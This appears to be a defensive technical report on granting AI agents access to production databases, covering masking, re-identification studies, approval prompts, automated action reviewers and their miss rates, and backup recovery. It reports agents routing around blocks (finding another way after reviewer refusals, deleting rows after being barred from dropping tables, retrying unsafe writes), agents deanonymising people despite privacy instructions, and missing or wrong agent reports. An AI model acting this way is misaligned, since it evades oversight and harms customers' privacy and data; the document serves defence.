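Dynamic masking works only if the agent uses the right role. PostgreSQL Anonymizer's *Security* shows that a table's owner can still read the real data, so an agent that finds the owner's credential can too. The extension itself can also be vulnerable, and Dalibo's *PostgreSQL Anonymizer 3.2* (2026) fixed three critical flaws that could let a user gain superuser privileges.

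Noise is especially weak under dynamic masking, because the extension draws a new random value for every query. Suppose it shifts an $80 refund by up to 33% in either direction, with all shifts equally likely. The average of *n* answers then has a typical error of

$80 × 0.33 / √(3*n*)

One answer is typically about $15 off, but the average of 1,000 answers is off by about 48 cents, and an agent can run that many queries with a short script. Static masking avoids this attack because the copy contains only one altered value for each original value.

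### When masking must run

Masking has to finish before anyone can connect to the copy. Otherwise the agent may read real data, which can remain in its context and logs after the masking.

Neon's *Data anonymization* describes a static masking process that is still in beta. Neon creates a branch with the parent's real data. The customer then defines and applies masking rules, and Neon blocks connections while the masking runs. In the web console, the customer has to start the masking manually. Through the API, masking starts automatically only if the request sets `start_anonymization` to true, as Neon's *Create anonymized branch* shows.

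A branch can therefore exist for some time with real data in it. Neon's documentation mentions connecting with SQL to add rules only after the first masking, but it doesn't state whether an unmasked branch would refuse a connection. The example in Neon's *Data anonymization API reference* returns a complete connection string, password included, in reply to the creation request. A safe setup keeps that reply from the agent:

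1. A script that the agent can't access creates the branch, sends all the masking rules and starts the masking in the same request.
2. The script checks the branch's status until it reads `anonymized`.
3. The script looks for real values in a few sensitive columns.
4. Only then does it give the agent a connection string.

The third step is useful because a successful status means only that Neon applied the rules it received. Updating the rules replaces the whole list, so a script that sends only a new rule before the first masking would leave every other column unmasked. Teams that run the extension themselves also have reason to check because, according to PostgreSQL Anonymizer's *Permanently remove sensitive data*, the parallel version of static masking can fail partway and leave some tables masked and others unchanged.

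Masking also cancels much of the storage saving from copy-on-write, because PostgreSQL rewrites every row of a table that has a masked column. If such tables make up 40 GB of a 100 GB database, the branch needs about 40 GB of new storage, compared with 0.5 GB for the agent's edits in the earlier example. Neon suggests masking a staging branch and creating the development branches from it, so that a team stores the rewritten rows only once and new branches never contain the unmasked values.

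Another option is to mask the data during export, so that no unmasked copy exists. PostgreSQL Anonymizer's *Backup Masking (aka Anonymous Dumps)* says the export should also leave out the masking rules, because masked users shouldn't have access to them.

### Counting how many people look alike

PostgreSQL Anonymizer's *Masking Views* recommends using k-anonymity to assess the risk of re-identification. A table is k-anonymous if each person in it is indistinguishable from at least *k* − 1 others on the columns that an outsider might know, called indirect identifiers. The table's *k* is the size of the smallest group of rows that share the same values in those columns.

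With exact postcodes and birth dates, each of the six customers is alone, so *k* = 1. Generalising both columns gives two groups:

| Postcode | Born | Customers | Latest orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47xxx | 1980s | 3 | desk lamp, kettle, backpack |
| 42xxx | 1970s | 3 | insulin pen case, insulin pen case, insulin pen case |

Now *k* = 3, so Eva's neighbour can't tell which of the three rows in the second group is hers. But *k* only measures how many people look alike, not what else they have in common. All three bought an insulin pen case, so the neighbour still learns what Eva ordered and can guess that somebody in her household has diabetes.

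It is also sensitive to rare combinations. If Finn had been born in 1939, he would be the only customer in his group and *k* would fall to 1. The shop would have to remove his row or widen the age bands for everybody.

Each additional column makes such combinations more common. If 50,000 customers are spread evenly over 100 postcode areas and eight decades of birth, each group has about 62 people. If an outsider also knows in which of 24 months a customer last ordered, the average group shrinks to 2.6. Adding 20 product categories creates far more combinations than customers, and nearly everyone is alone in their group. An agent that can read the shop's full order history has all of these details, so a good *k* for the customers table alone gives little reassurance.

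The calculation leaves out free text. A support ticket might read "Eva here again, I coach the juniors at the swimming club and the pen case leaks." A masking rule for the name column doesn't change this message, and deleting "Eva" from it still leaves her coaching role, which could identify her. PostgreSQL Anonymizer's *3- Anonymous Dumps* recommends removing such text entirely. That would also remove any prompt injections in the tickets, which masking names does not do.

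### Re-identification before language models

People can be identified in data without names. In 2000, Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, sex and date of birth were enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later matched film ratings that Netflix had published without names to public IMDb profiles. In 2019, Luc Rocher and colleagues estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. They also used their model to address the common defence that an attacker can't be sure of a match in an incomplete dataset because the real person may be missing from it.

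These attacks took expertise. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do the same work from plain instructions. Each agent had to identify one of 1,000 Netflix users from a few of that user's ratings, with half the scores changed by a star and the dates moved by up to three weeks. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the original hand-built method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all of them succeeded at least 97% of the time. The real task is harder, since an attacker may have far more than 1,000 candidates and no guarantee that the person is among them.

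Ko and colleagues also gave agents pairs of datasets, one anonymised and one with further information about the same people. Claude 4.5 linked the right person in 16 of the 20 cases where the task was harmless and didn't mention identification. The test was small and each pair contained a true match, but the shop could easily create the same conditions by leaving a mailing list in the folder where its agent works on the masked copy.

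### Identifying people from their own words

An agent can use free text to search for a person without a second database. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the names and links from the data of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. An agent with web search correctly identified 226 of them and named the wrong person in 25 cases, at $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their profiles are easier to find than those who try to stay anonymous.

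Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether models could identify people from interviews and how well several defences prevented it. They generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. The five strongest of 15 model configurations identified 47.0% to 48.3% of these people. Masking named entities, such as people and places, did little. In a sample of interviews that models had identified, at least one attacker still succeeded in 85.3% of cases after masking. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, halving average accuracy.

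An instruction to protect privacy had the largest effect, cutting accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had found it during its search. A shop that relied on such an instruction could have customers' names in its agent's context and logs even if the agent never reported them.

These people had public careers, so the rates for ordinary customers should be much lower. Wen and Li also tested 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published in redacted form, and verified matches for 43 (3.4%). Most support tickets reveal less than an interview, but even a 1% rate would identify 100 people in a copy with 10,000 customers' tickets.

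### What the law counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. It treats data as anonymous only if no one could identify the person, directly or indirectly, by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and available technology. Removing names therefore isn't enough. Data that was anonymous when an investigator needed several days to identify someone may no longer be anonymous once an agent can do it for $4.

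In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data can be personal for the sender without being personal for the recipient, if the recipient can't reasonably identify anyone. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the list linking the codes to people. However, the Court held that a sender's duty to tell people which recipients will get their data depends on whether the sender itself can identify those people when it collects the data.

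The shop is in the Board's position. It has the production database, so a masked copy remains personal data in its hands if it can match the rows to real customers. Replacing the ids wouldn't change this if the copy kept the exact time and amount of every order, which the shop could match to production. Its duties on deletion, purpose and storage time therefore still apply to the copy. A company that runs the model for the shop may be in Deloitte's position, but that is hard to argue if it receives tickets from which its model could identify the customer.

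The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025. The draft treats pseudonymised data as personal even when someone else holds the information needed to identify people. The judgment came later and rejects that as a general rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding the recipient's perspective to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the change in February 2026. The change can take effect only if Parliament and the Council adopt it.

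In the US, HIPAA is more specific and offers two ways to de-identify patient data. Under Safe Harbor, a clinic removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, email addresses, most parts of a postcode and all dates more precise than a year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify a patient. Under the second method, a qualified expert determines that the risk of identification is very small and documents the reasons. Safe Harbor is easier to automate, but a column-by-column script would miss a date or a name in a doctor's notes. The expert would have to consider who will receive the data, and an agent with web search is more capable of identifying patients than most recipients are.

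### What the copy loses

Masking can hide the fault the agent is looking for. The shop's refund bug shows up in orders where `refunded_cents` equals `total_cents`. If a masking rule adds separate noise to the two columns, the amounts almost never match, and the agent's query finds no faulty orders. The shop has to leave both columns unmasked for this task, even though exact amounts make it easier to match orders to customers. The same problem arises with Upsun's user 7, because the unusual details that trigger the bug also identify the person.

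Masking can also create faults. The extension's older functions for generating fake data choose from only 1,000 values per category. In a table of 38 customers, at least two are more likely than not to get the same fake email address. If the database requires unique addresses, the masking fails. Otherwise, the agent may report duplicate accounts that don't exist in production.

Masking can also hide performance problems. PostgreSQL decides how to run a query partly from statistics about the values in each column. Suppose one city postcode has 5,000 of the shop's customers and most others have about 20. If masking spreads the customers evenly over random postcodes, a search that is slow only for that postcode will look fast everywhere. Dynamic masking keeps the real values, but according to Crunchy Data's *PostgreSQL Anonymizer*, masked roles can't use EXPLAIN, the command that shows how PostgreSQL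 plans to run a query, so an agent with a masked role can't examine the plan for a slow search.

There is little evidence on how much masking reduces the quality of an agent's work. Neither Khoeurn and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues compared real values with masked ones. Warnings that scrubbed data hides bugs come largely from companies that sell copies of production databases. A team can test this by giving an agent a masked copy from before a past bug was fixed and checking whether the agent finds the cause.

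Masking rules can also become outdated when the database changes. If a developer adds a `delivery_note` column to the orders table and forgets to write a rule for it, the next masked copy will contain any door codes customers wrote in it. Neon's masked branches have this weakness because their rules list columns one by one. PostgreSQL Anonymizer's *Privacy By Default* describes a setting that replaces every column's data with a default or empty value unless a developer has exempted the column or written a rule for it, so forgotten columns don't expose data. The setting is off by default because masking fails on columns that must have a value but have no default.

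## Approval, checks and recovery for writes

After the refund repair is tested on a branch, somebody still has to change the live table to correct the real orders. If the shop lets the agent make that change, a person can approve it before it runs, the database can check it as it runs, and a backup can help reverse it afterwards.

### What the approver sees

| Shown to the approver | Example in the shop | What the approver can miss |
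|---|---|---|
| The statement | `UPDATE orders SET refunded_cents = 3000 WHERE status = 'partly_returned'` | how many orders have that status |
| A row count | 412 rows in orders | which rows, and changes in other tables |
| Before and after | order 17: refund $80, then $30 | effects outside the compared tables |

Most approval prompts in released products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The products preview results mainly for file edits. A careful approver may still be unable to judge the command because the necessary information may lie outside it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out.

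A row count helps an approver judge a write, but it can leave out rows that the write deletes indirectly. In an invented test case from *TAP* (2026), an agent refreshes a garden shop's product catalogue with REPLACE INTO, a MySQL command that deletes each matching row before inserting the new version. A recent migration had linked reviews to products so that deleting a product also deletes its reviews. The approver might see that the command affects 15,627 products, but the command would also delete 57,946 reviews.

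Comparing the data before and after would reveal the missing reviews. If the agent has tried the change on a branch, Gou and colleagues' row-level comparison can show the differences. Software can also make the comparison in production, just before the commit. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent approved to mark an invoice as paid. A trigger (code the database runs automatically when a table changes) also adds a notification that nobody approved. The paper's system holds the transaction open, compares the recorded changes with the approved ones and rolls back both writes.

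In tests on 206 public business tasks, the system let every correct run through and stopped every incorrect commit. However, a shop would have to specify the right outcome for each kind of task. A person also shouldn't do the comparison while the transaction is open, because order 17 would stay locked until they answered.

### How often people approve

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative because it replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working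 on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database would be.

Many people bypass permission prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start that way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same reaction among users of OpenAI's Codex. Some give the agent full access, and a sizeable minority inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything.

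*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that didn't make the effect clear contributed to 31. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. It concludes that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may reflect fatigue, and that prompts should show whether an action can be reversed.

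People who approve fewer actions by hand may still be watching the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence from Anthropic that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. An interruption can stop a long task that is going wrong, but it may come too late when the damage is fast, as when PocketOS lost its volume in nine seconds.

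### Automatic permission checks

Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model review an agent's actions in place of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's version with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found another way to proceed in four cases and asked a person in three. The reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its task. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

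Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it did somewhat worse in an earlier test on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which agents had overstepped. It blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

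According to that post, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not their results. This keeps text planted in a support ticket from influencing the reviewer. But if the agent previews an update and finds 40,000 matching orders, the reviewer doesn't see that number.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, which is sound advice for teams that rarely get such requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they read some requests, although they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

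### Constraints and row limits

A constraint is a rule that the database checks on every write, whoever approved it. This one rejects a negative refund or a refund larger than the order:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ADD CONSTRAINT refund_in_range
  CHECK (refunded_cents BETWEEN 0 AND total_cents);
```

Checking that each value is valid would not stop an agent from setting every refund to zero, because zero is a valid refund. *Soteria* (2026) includes a rule that rejects any UPDATE or DELETE without a WHERE clause before the SQL reaches the database. That catches a forgotten clause, but `WHERE id > 0` satisfies the rule and still matches every order.

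Counting the affected rows is more reliable. In PostgreSQL, a trigger can do this:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION limit_agent_rows() RETURNS trigger AS $$
BEGIN
  IF session_user = 'refund_agent'
     AND (SELECT count(*) FROM changed) > 20 THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'More than 20 orders in one statement';
  END IF;
  RETURN NULL;
END $$ LANGUAGE plpgsql;

CREATE TRIGGER row_limit AFTER UPDATE ON orders
  REFERENCING NEW TABLE AS changed
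  FOR EACH STATEMENT EXECUTE FUNCTION limit_agent_rows();
```

If the agent's statement changes 21 orders, PostgreSQL undoes all 21 changes and returns the error. The agent could still change more orders by splitting them across several smaller statements. The agent must also log in under a role that doesn't own the table, since an owner can remove both the constraint and the trigger.

### Asking agents to respect six rules

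Most databases can't declare rules that involve several rows or tables as simple constraints, so a team might put them in the agent's prompt instead. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) tested this in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, using a university database and six rules missing from its schema. For example, an instructor could have at most five advisees, and no two people could share an email address, even across the students and instructors tables.

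Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra each attempted one insert or update task for each of six rules, five times per task, for a total of 60 trials. The prompt didn't mention the rules, and none of the 60 answers included any checks. A second round repeated the trials with all six rules in the prompt.

| What the SQL did with the rules in the prompt | Trials |
|---|---|
| Wrote only if a condition held, and otherwise did nothing without an error | 40 |
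| Checked the rule, then raised an error if the write would break it | 15 |
| Checked nothing | 4 |
| Empty answer | 1 |

In the 40 trials with a silent condition, an agent could treat an insert as successful even though the database had added no student. The refund correction suggested earlier for a branch applies only if the old amount is unchanged, so an agent could make the same mistake there unless it checks how many rows it changed.

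The 15 answers that raised an error look safer, but a check followed by a separate write can fail when two transactions overlap. This is called a race condition. Suppose an instructor has four advisees:

1. Transaction A counts four advisees, so there is room for one more.
2. Transaction B also counts four and reaches the same conclusion.
3. A adds a student and commits. The instructor now has five.
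4. B adds another student and commits. The instructor has six, and neither transaction received an error.

PostgreSQL allows this under its default settings. Some of the 15 answers used locks to prevent it. Locking the instructor's row works only if every other writer takes the same lock. Locking whole tables blocks all other writers, and one answer locked seven of the database's eight tables to insert a single row. Only one of the 60 answers used PostgreSQL's strictest transaction setting, SERIALIZABLE, which would make one of two such transactions fail so that it could be retried.

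Kalumin and Deshpande read the SQL without running it, and they used only one task per rule. The trials support their proposal to enforce such rules inside the database, and they built a PostgreSQL extension to do this. The extension is a prototype with hand-written code for each kind of rule, so most teams would have to use triggers with suitable locks instead.

### Guards against outdated information

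An agent can also write something that was right when it read the data but is wrong by the time it commits. A commit guard checks for this at the moment of the write. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three kinds. If the shop's agent has read order 17 and is about to lower its refund from $80 to $30, they would respond as follows:

| Change while the agent was working | Any change blocks the write | A change to the row blocks it | A failed condition blocks it |
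|---|---|---|---|
| A staff member corrects the refund on order 17 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| A staff member adds a note to order 17 | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| A customer places order 901 | blocked | allowed | allowed |

The third guard repeats the agent's conditions inside the UPDATE, for example that the refund is still $80.

Zheng and colleagues tested 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role, on PostgreSQL. Just before each write, they had another program change the data, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in a way that made the write unsafe. Without a guard, 45.5% of 3,520 scripted writes were unsafe. A separate check before the write did no better, because the data changed between the check and the write. A guard against any change, a row guard and a condition guard each stopped every unsafe write under these conditions. In 1,600 cases with a harmless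 change, the guard against any change blocked every write, the row guard blocked 80% and the condition guard blocked none.

The condition guard checks only the conditions on its list, and it missed all five hazards that the researchers had left off. The row guard caught three of these and missed the two that involved other tables. In one of the two, the agent deleted a record that another job had just begun to use. An added lookup for such uses still failed in all 100 trials in which the two transactions overlapped, for the same reason as the advisee count. The lookup worked in all 100 trials when both transactions first locked the same row.

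The agent shouldn't supply the row's version number from memory. When the row guard relied on a number written by the model, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. A wrong guess could match the row's new version, so the guard did not detect that the row had changed. When the software recorded the number itself, no unsafe writes passed.

Agents also responded better to specific refusals. They retried an unsafe write after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy. The rate fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value. These models were small and ran locally, so larger ones may retry less often.

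### Four ways to recover

| Method | What it can undo | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | changes in an open transaction | after the commit |
| Delayed deletion | the deletion of a table, disk or project that the provider still holds | after the waiting period, or if the mistake was a wrong update |
| Point-in-time recovery | wrong updates and deletions, by restoring an earlier moment | if the log is missing, or disappeared with the database |
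| Separately stored backup | the loss of the database and everything kept beside it | for changes made since the backup |

Rollback differs between databases. PostgreSQL can roll back a DROP TABLE, but MySQL commits automatically before it runs one, so the table is gone.

Point-in-time recovery starts from a full backup and replays the log of later changes up to just before a mistake. PostgreSQL doesn't save that log for recovery unless somebody turns archiving on. Without archiving, a team can restore only the last full backup.

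Railway introduced delayed deletion in its API because of the PocketOS case. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already did. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays the deletion of a volume's backups and keeps disaster backups at another site. Under the new rule, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion itself. But a volume deleted on Friday evening is gone by Sunday evening, and the delay doesn't protect tables that an agent empties with SQL.

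### What decides the damage

In a November 2026 study, Kaya and colleagues asked whether the model, a filter in front of the database or the database engine matters most when an agent makes a mistake. They first used scripts instead of the model to make 22 typical mistakes on four engines, including dropping tables, changing every row and running a staging clean-up on production. They then tried to recover the data.

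| Engine | Mistakes that caused permanent loss without a backup | With the vendor's minimum backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 tested | none |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 tested | none |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 tested | none |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 tested | none |

The last column shows that the documented backup procedures work, but it doesn't account for legitimate changes that a restore could erase, because nobody had made any between the backup and the mistake. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by the mistake was still there after the restore, so a team has to check the accounts separately.

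The second part is the agent trials described earlier. The next table gives, for five of the nine engines, the share of trials that lost protected rows, out of 432 trials per engine and access level. The "Original rows" figures exclude trials that lost only a backup copy.

| Engine | Lost at first | Lost after the engine's own undo | Original rows, default access | Original rows, restricted role |
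|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0% |

Cassandra did best because it takes a snapshot before emptying or dropping a table. ClickHouse keeps dropped tables for eight minutes by default. Kaya and colleagues ran the recovery within seconds, so ClickHouse would do worse if nobody noticed the loss within those eight minutes.

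The restricted roles helped greatly on Valkey because they blocked the commands that wipe a whole database. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the roles blocked dropping and emptying tables but still allowed DELETE. In the task about freeing disk space, the agent tried to drop or empty a table, was blocked, and then deleted rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. A filter for dangerous patterns blocked some mistakes that the roles allowed, but the same people wrote the filter and the list of mistakes. Neither protection stopped a staging clean-up from running on production.

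The study doesn't identify a single best option. Permanent loss varied about as much between models as between engines, and only three of the seven hypotheses set in advance passed their tests. The researchers make a database tool, and they tested no large commercial model. Their clearest practical finding is that a recovery method outside the agent's control can recover data after any of these mistakes, if someone notices them. In at least a fifth of the damaging trials, the agent's report was missing or wrong, usually because the agent reached its turn limit before writing one. Kaya and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the data itself to find what needs restoring.

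### A wrong price found after six hours

Suppose the shop also has a products table with 600 prices. At 9:00 the agent is supposed to cut lamp prices by 10%, but it leaves the category out of its update and cuts every price. A colleague notices at 15:00. By then, customers have placed 240 orders, and staff have deliberately changed three of the prices.

Restoring the whole database to 8:59 would correct the prices but delete the 240 orders, which customers have already paid for. Dividing the current prices by 0.9 wouldn't recover every original price, because products at $19.95 and $19.96 both became $17.96 after rounding.

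It is better to restore the 8:59 version to a separate database and copy only the old prices into production as a table called `old_products`. A developer can then run:

```sql
UPDATE products p
SET price_cents = o.price_cents
FROM old_products o
WHERE p.id = o.id
  AND p.category <> 'lamps'
  AND p.price_cents = round(o.price_cents * 0.9);
```

The last condition skips the three prices that staff have changed since. The lamps keep their discount, and all 240 orders survive.

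Those orders still have the wrong prices. If they would normally have brought in $12,000 and none included a lamp, the shop is $1,200 short. Someone at the shop has to decide whether to ask the customers for the difference or accept the loss.

### What no restore reverses

A restore changes only the database, so it can't recall the 240 confirmation emails or return a payment. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) distinguishes effects that a system can roll back from those it can only compensate for. A second email can correct the first, and a new payment can offset a mistaken one. Disclosed data has no equivalent remedy. The shop can replace a leaked password, but customers can't easily change their home address.

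Restoring an old state can cause new errors outside the database. If the shop pays a refund at 10:00 and later restores its database to its 8:59 state, the refund looks unpaid, and an agent may pay it again. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar danger when a payment succeeds but the reply gets lost.

Recovery therefore doesn't make write access safe on its own. It can undo only damage inside the database, and only if somebody notices in time and the agent can't delete the backups. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club got their data back only because their providers held copies that the customers couldn't see. In the file incidents that Zhong and colleagues studied, 40% of the harm with a known outcome was unrecoverable. The share should be lower for well-run databases, because people are more likely to report serious losses and files on a laptop often have no backup.

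Being able to restore the database is enough protection for some writes. If a shop has tested point-in-time recovery and keeps its backups under another account, an agent that edits product descriptions can do little lasting harm. But one that issues refunds can send out money before anyone checks the table.

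## What to settle before an agent gets access

A data-access policy is a written decision about who or what may use certain data. It records who made the decision, what the access is for and when it ends. A permission setting, such as the grant that lets refund_reader read the orders table, carries out that decision. The policy and the setting are each incomplete without the other, because the database enforces only the setting and will keep enforcing it for years after everyone has forgotten why it exists.

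### Why the order matters

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post about agents' identities, describes early deployments as putting features and immediate value ahead of security. The shop, for example, could connect an agent on Monday with a role that can read every table. If nobody checks the columns until Friday, the agent could read 2,000 support tickets before anyone notices that customers describe illnesses in them.

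The developer can revoke the permission in seconds, but the model provider already has a copy of the data, and there are more copies in the saved transcripts and logs. If nobody turned on query logging, the shop can't list the customers affected. It is also too late to choose a provider with better terms. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis when it uses the data, so the shop can't add one afterwards.

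A team may not know what access an agent needs until the agent has tried the job. The first attempt can use the schema and some invented rows, which contain no customer data. The team can then use the failed queries to identify which tables to consider granting access to.

### Data, purpose and owner

The shop first has to decide which data is sensitive and find out where it is.

| Kind of data | In the database | Other places |
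|---|---|---|
| Contact details | customers | backups, branches, mailing lists |
| Free text, possibly about health | support_tickets | staff email |
| Purchases linked to a customer number | orders | payment provider, accounts |
| Passwords and keys | any settings table | hosting provider, developers' machines |

An administrator can list every column without reading any rows, and an agent could draft the classification from that list. But nobody can tell from the column name `message` that customers write about their diabetes there, so a person has to read a sample of the rows. The GDPR gives health data extra protection. A shop that skips the sample may grant access to a table because its name sounds harmless.

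The agent's purpose should be narrow enough to rule out some queries. "Engineering support" covers almost any query, whereas "find and correct orders refunded in full after a partial return" identifies one table and when the work is done. The GDPR also requires one of six legal bases for processing personal data, such as the customer's consent, a contract with the customer or the company's legitimate interests. A company relying on legitimate interests has to weigh them against the customer's interests, which is easier for a refund repair that reads no names than for an agent that reads everything.

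Someone then has to own the access. According to DIGIT, a UK technology news site, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says a human must be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it gets. Salomon and colleagues give different people the roles of fixing a risky arrangement and accepting its risk for a limited period. In the shop, the developer could do the fixing and the manager could accept the risk, so that a developer in a hurry doesn't approve their own request. Access without an owner tends to stay in place, as Digi's forgotten test database did.

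### A separate identity for each agent

People commonly share their own passwords and keys with agents, and NIST warns that this makes it hard to establish who did what. If the shop's agent logs in as the developer, its mistakes appear in the log under the developer's name. If the agent shares the website's database role, the shop can't cut it off without taking the website offline. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

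*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), joint guidance from six security agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, also recommends a registry of approved agents. The team regularly checks running agents against the registry, and its systems refuse any agent that isn't listed. For the shop, comparing a spreadsheet of approved agents with PostgreSQL's list of login roles would be enough to find a forgotten `test_agent_2`. The comparison would miss an agent that runs under the developer's own account.

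### Credentials an agent could find

A credential inventory lists everything the agent could use to log in to a system, including credentials nobody meant it to use. The places to search include project files, MCP configurations, saved command-line logins and the hosting provider's stored settings. For each credential, the inventory records what it gives access to, who owns it and when it expires. The search should run under the agent's own account so that it finds what the agent could find. At PocketOS, such a search could have found the domain token before the agent did.

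Short lifetimes limit the harm from credentials that the search misses. If a thief copies a password at a random moment in its 90-day life, the password works for another 45 days on average, compared with 30 minutes for a credential that lasts an hour.

Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC gave similar advice in August 2026. Credentials should have the shortest viable lifetime, and a proxy can add them to an agent's requests so the agent never sees them. This keeps the agent from leaking the credentials or using them elsewhere, but the agent can still do anything the proxy allows. NIST also mentions tokens that work only with a cryptographic key held by the rightful user, so someone who steals only the token can't use it.

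### Railway's October 2026 breach

A credential can also leak from the company that stores it. Hosting providers keep environment variables for their customers, which are settings that an app receives when it starts. They often include a database password. In October 2026, attackers decrypted variables stored at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, describe how the attack began, and a November 2026 news report by TechRadar summarises the later steps:

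1. At 07:28 UTC on 20 October, the attackers exploited an unknown flaw in the machines that build customers' apps. They read a credential from a file on one of these machines.
2. Railway had meant the credential only for builds, but its task scheduler accepted it too. The attackers used it to read variables from other builds and to fetch a copy of Railway's own code.
3. In the code they found a misconfigured login mechanism, which gave them temporary cloud credentials.
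4. These led them to a production database of encrypted customer variables and to information on how to decrypt them.
5. Railway removed the attackers from its systems at 09:24 on 21 October.

The first credential had far more authority than its task required. The third step also shows the limit of short credential lifetimes, since attackers can still use temporary credentials until they expire. Encryption gave little protection once the attackers could reach both the variables and the means to decrypt them.

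Cooper and colleagues report that the attack affected at most about 100,000 Railway workspaces, or 1.85% of the total. EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026) reports that two days after the attack began, Railway could not tell which values the attackers had recovered. The attackers seem to have wanted keys for AI services, and the loss TechRadar reports is about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use, not stolen customer records. But a database password taken the same way would have given the attackers access to a customer's database.

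*Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026) advised every Railway customer to replace all stored variables immediately. It appeared at 20:44 on 21 October, more than eleven hours after the attackers had lost access. A stolen permanent database password would still have worked then, whereas a one-hour credential would have expired, and the attackers could have replaced it only if they had also taken the key used to issue new ones.

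Replacing passwords was also awkward, because Railway had paused all deployments and did not restore builds for every plan until late the next day. A shop that changed its database password immediately might have disconnected its own website. With an inventory, the shop could at least have worked out which passwords were urgent enough to change even if that caused an outage.

Other hosts had similar breaches in 2026. OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026) records one at a Taiwanese platform. After a breach at Vercel, the security company Trend Micro (2026) advised customers to eliminate long-lived secrets on such platforms and to design their systems in case the provider is compromised. An agent's password can therefore leak from the shop's host even if the agent never misuses it.

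### The model provider's terms

Most teams send data to an outside company when they use an agent. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models. Some of the others chose open models because regulations prevented them from sharing sensitive data.

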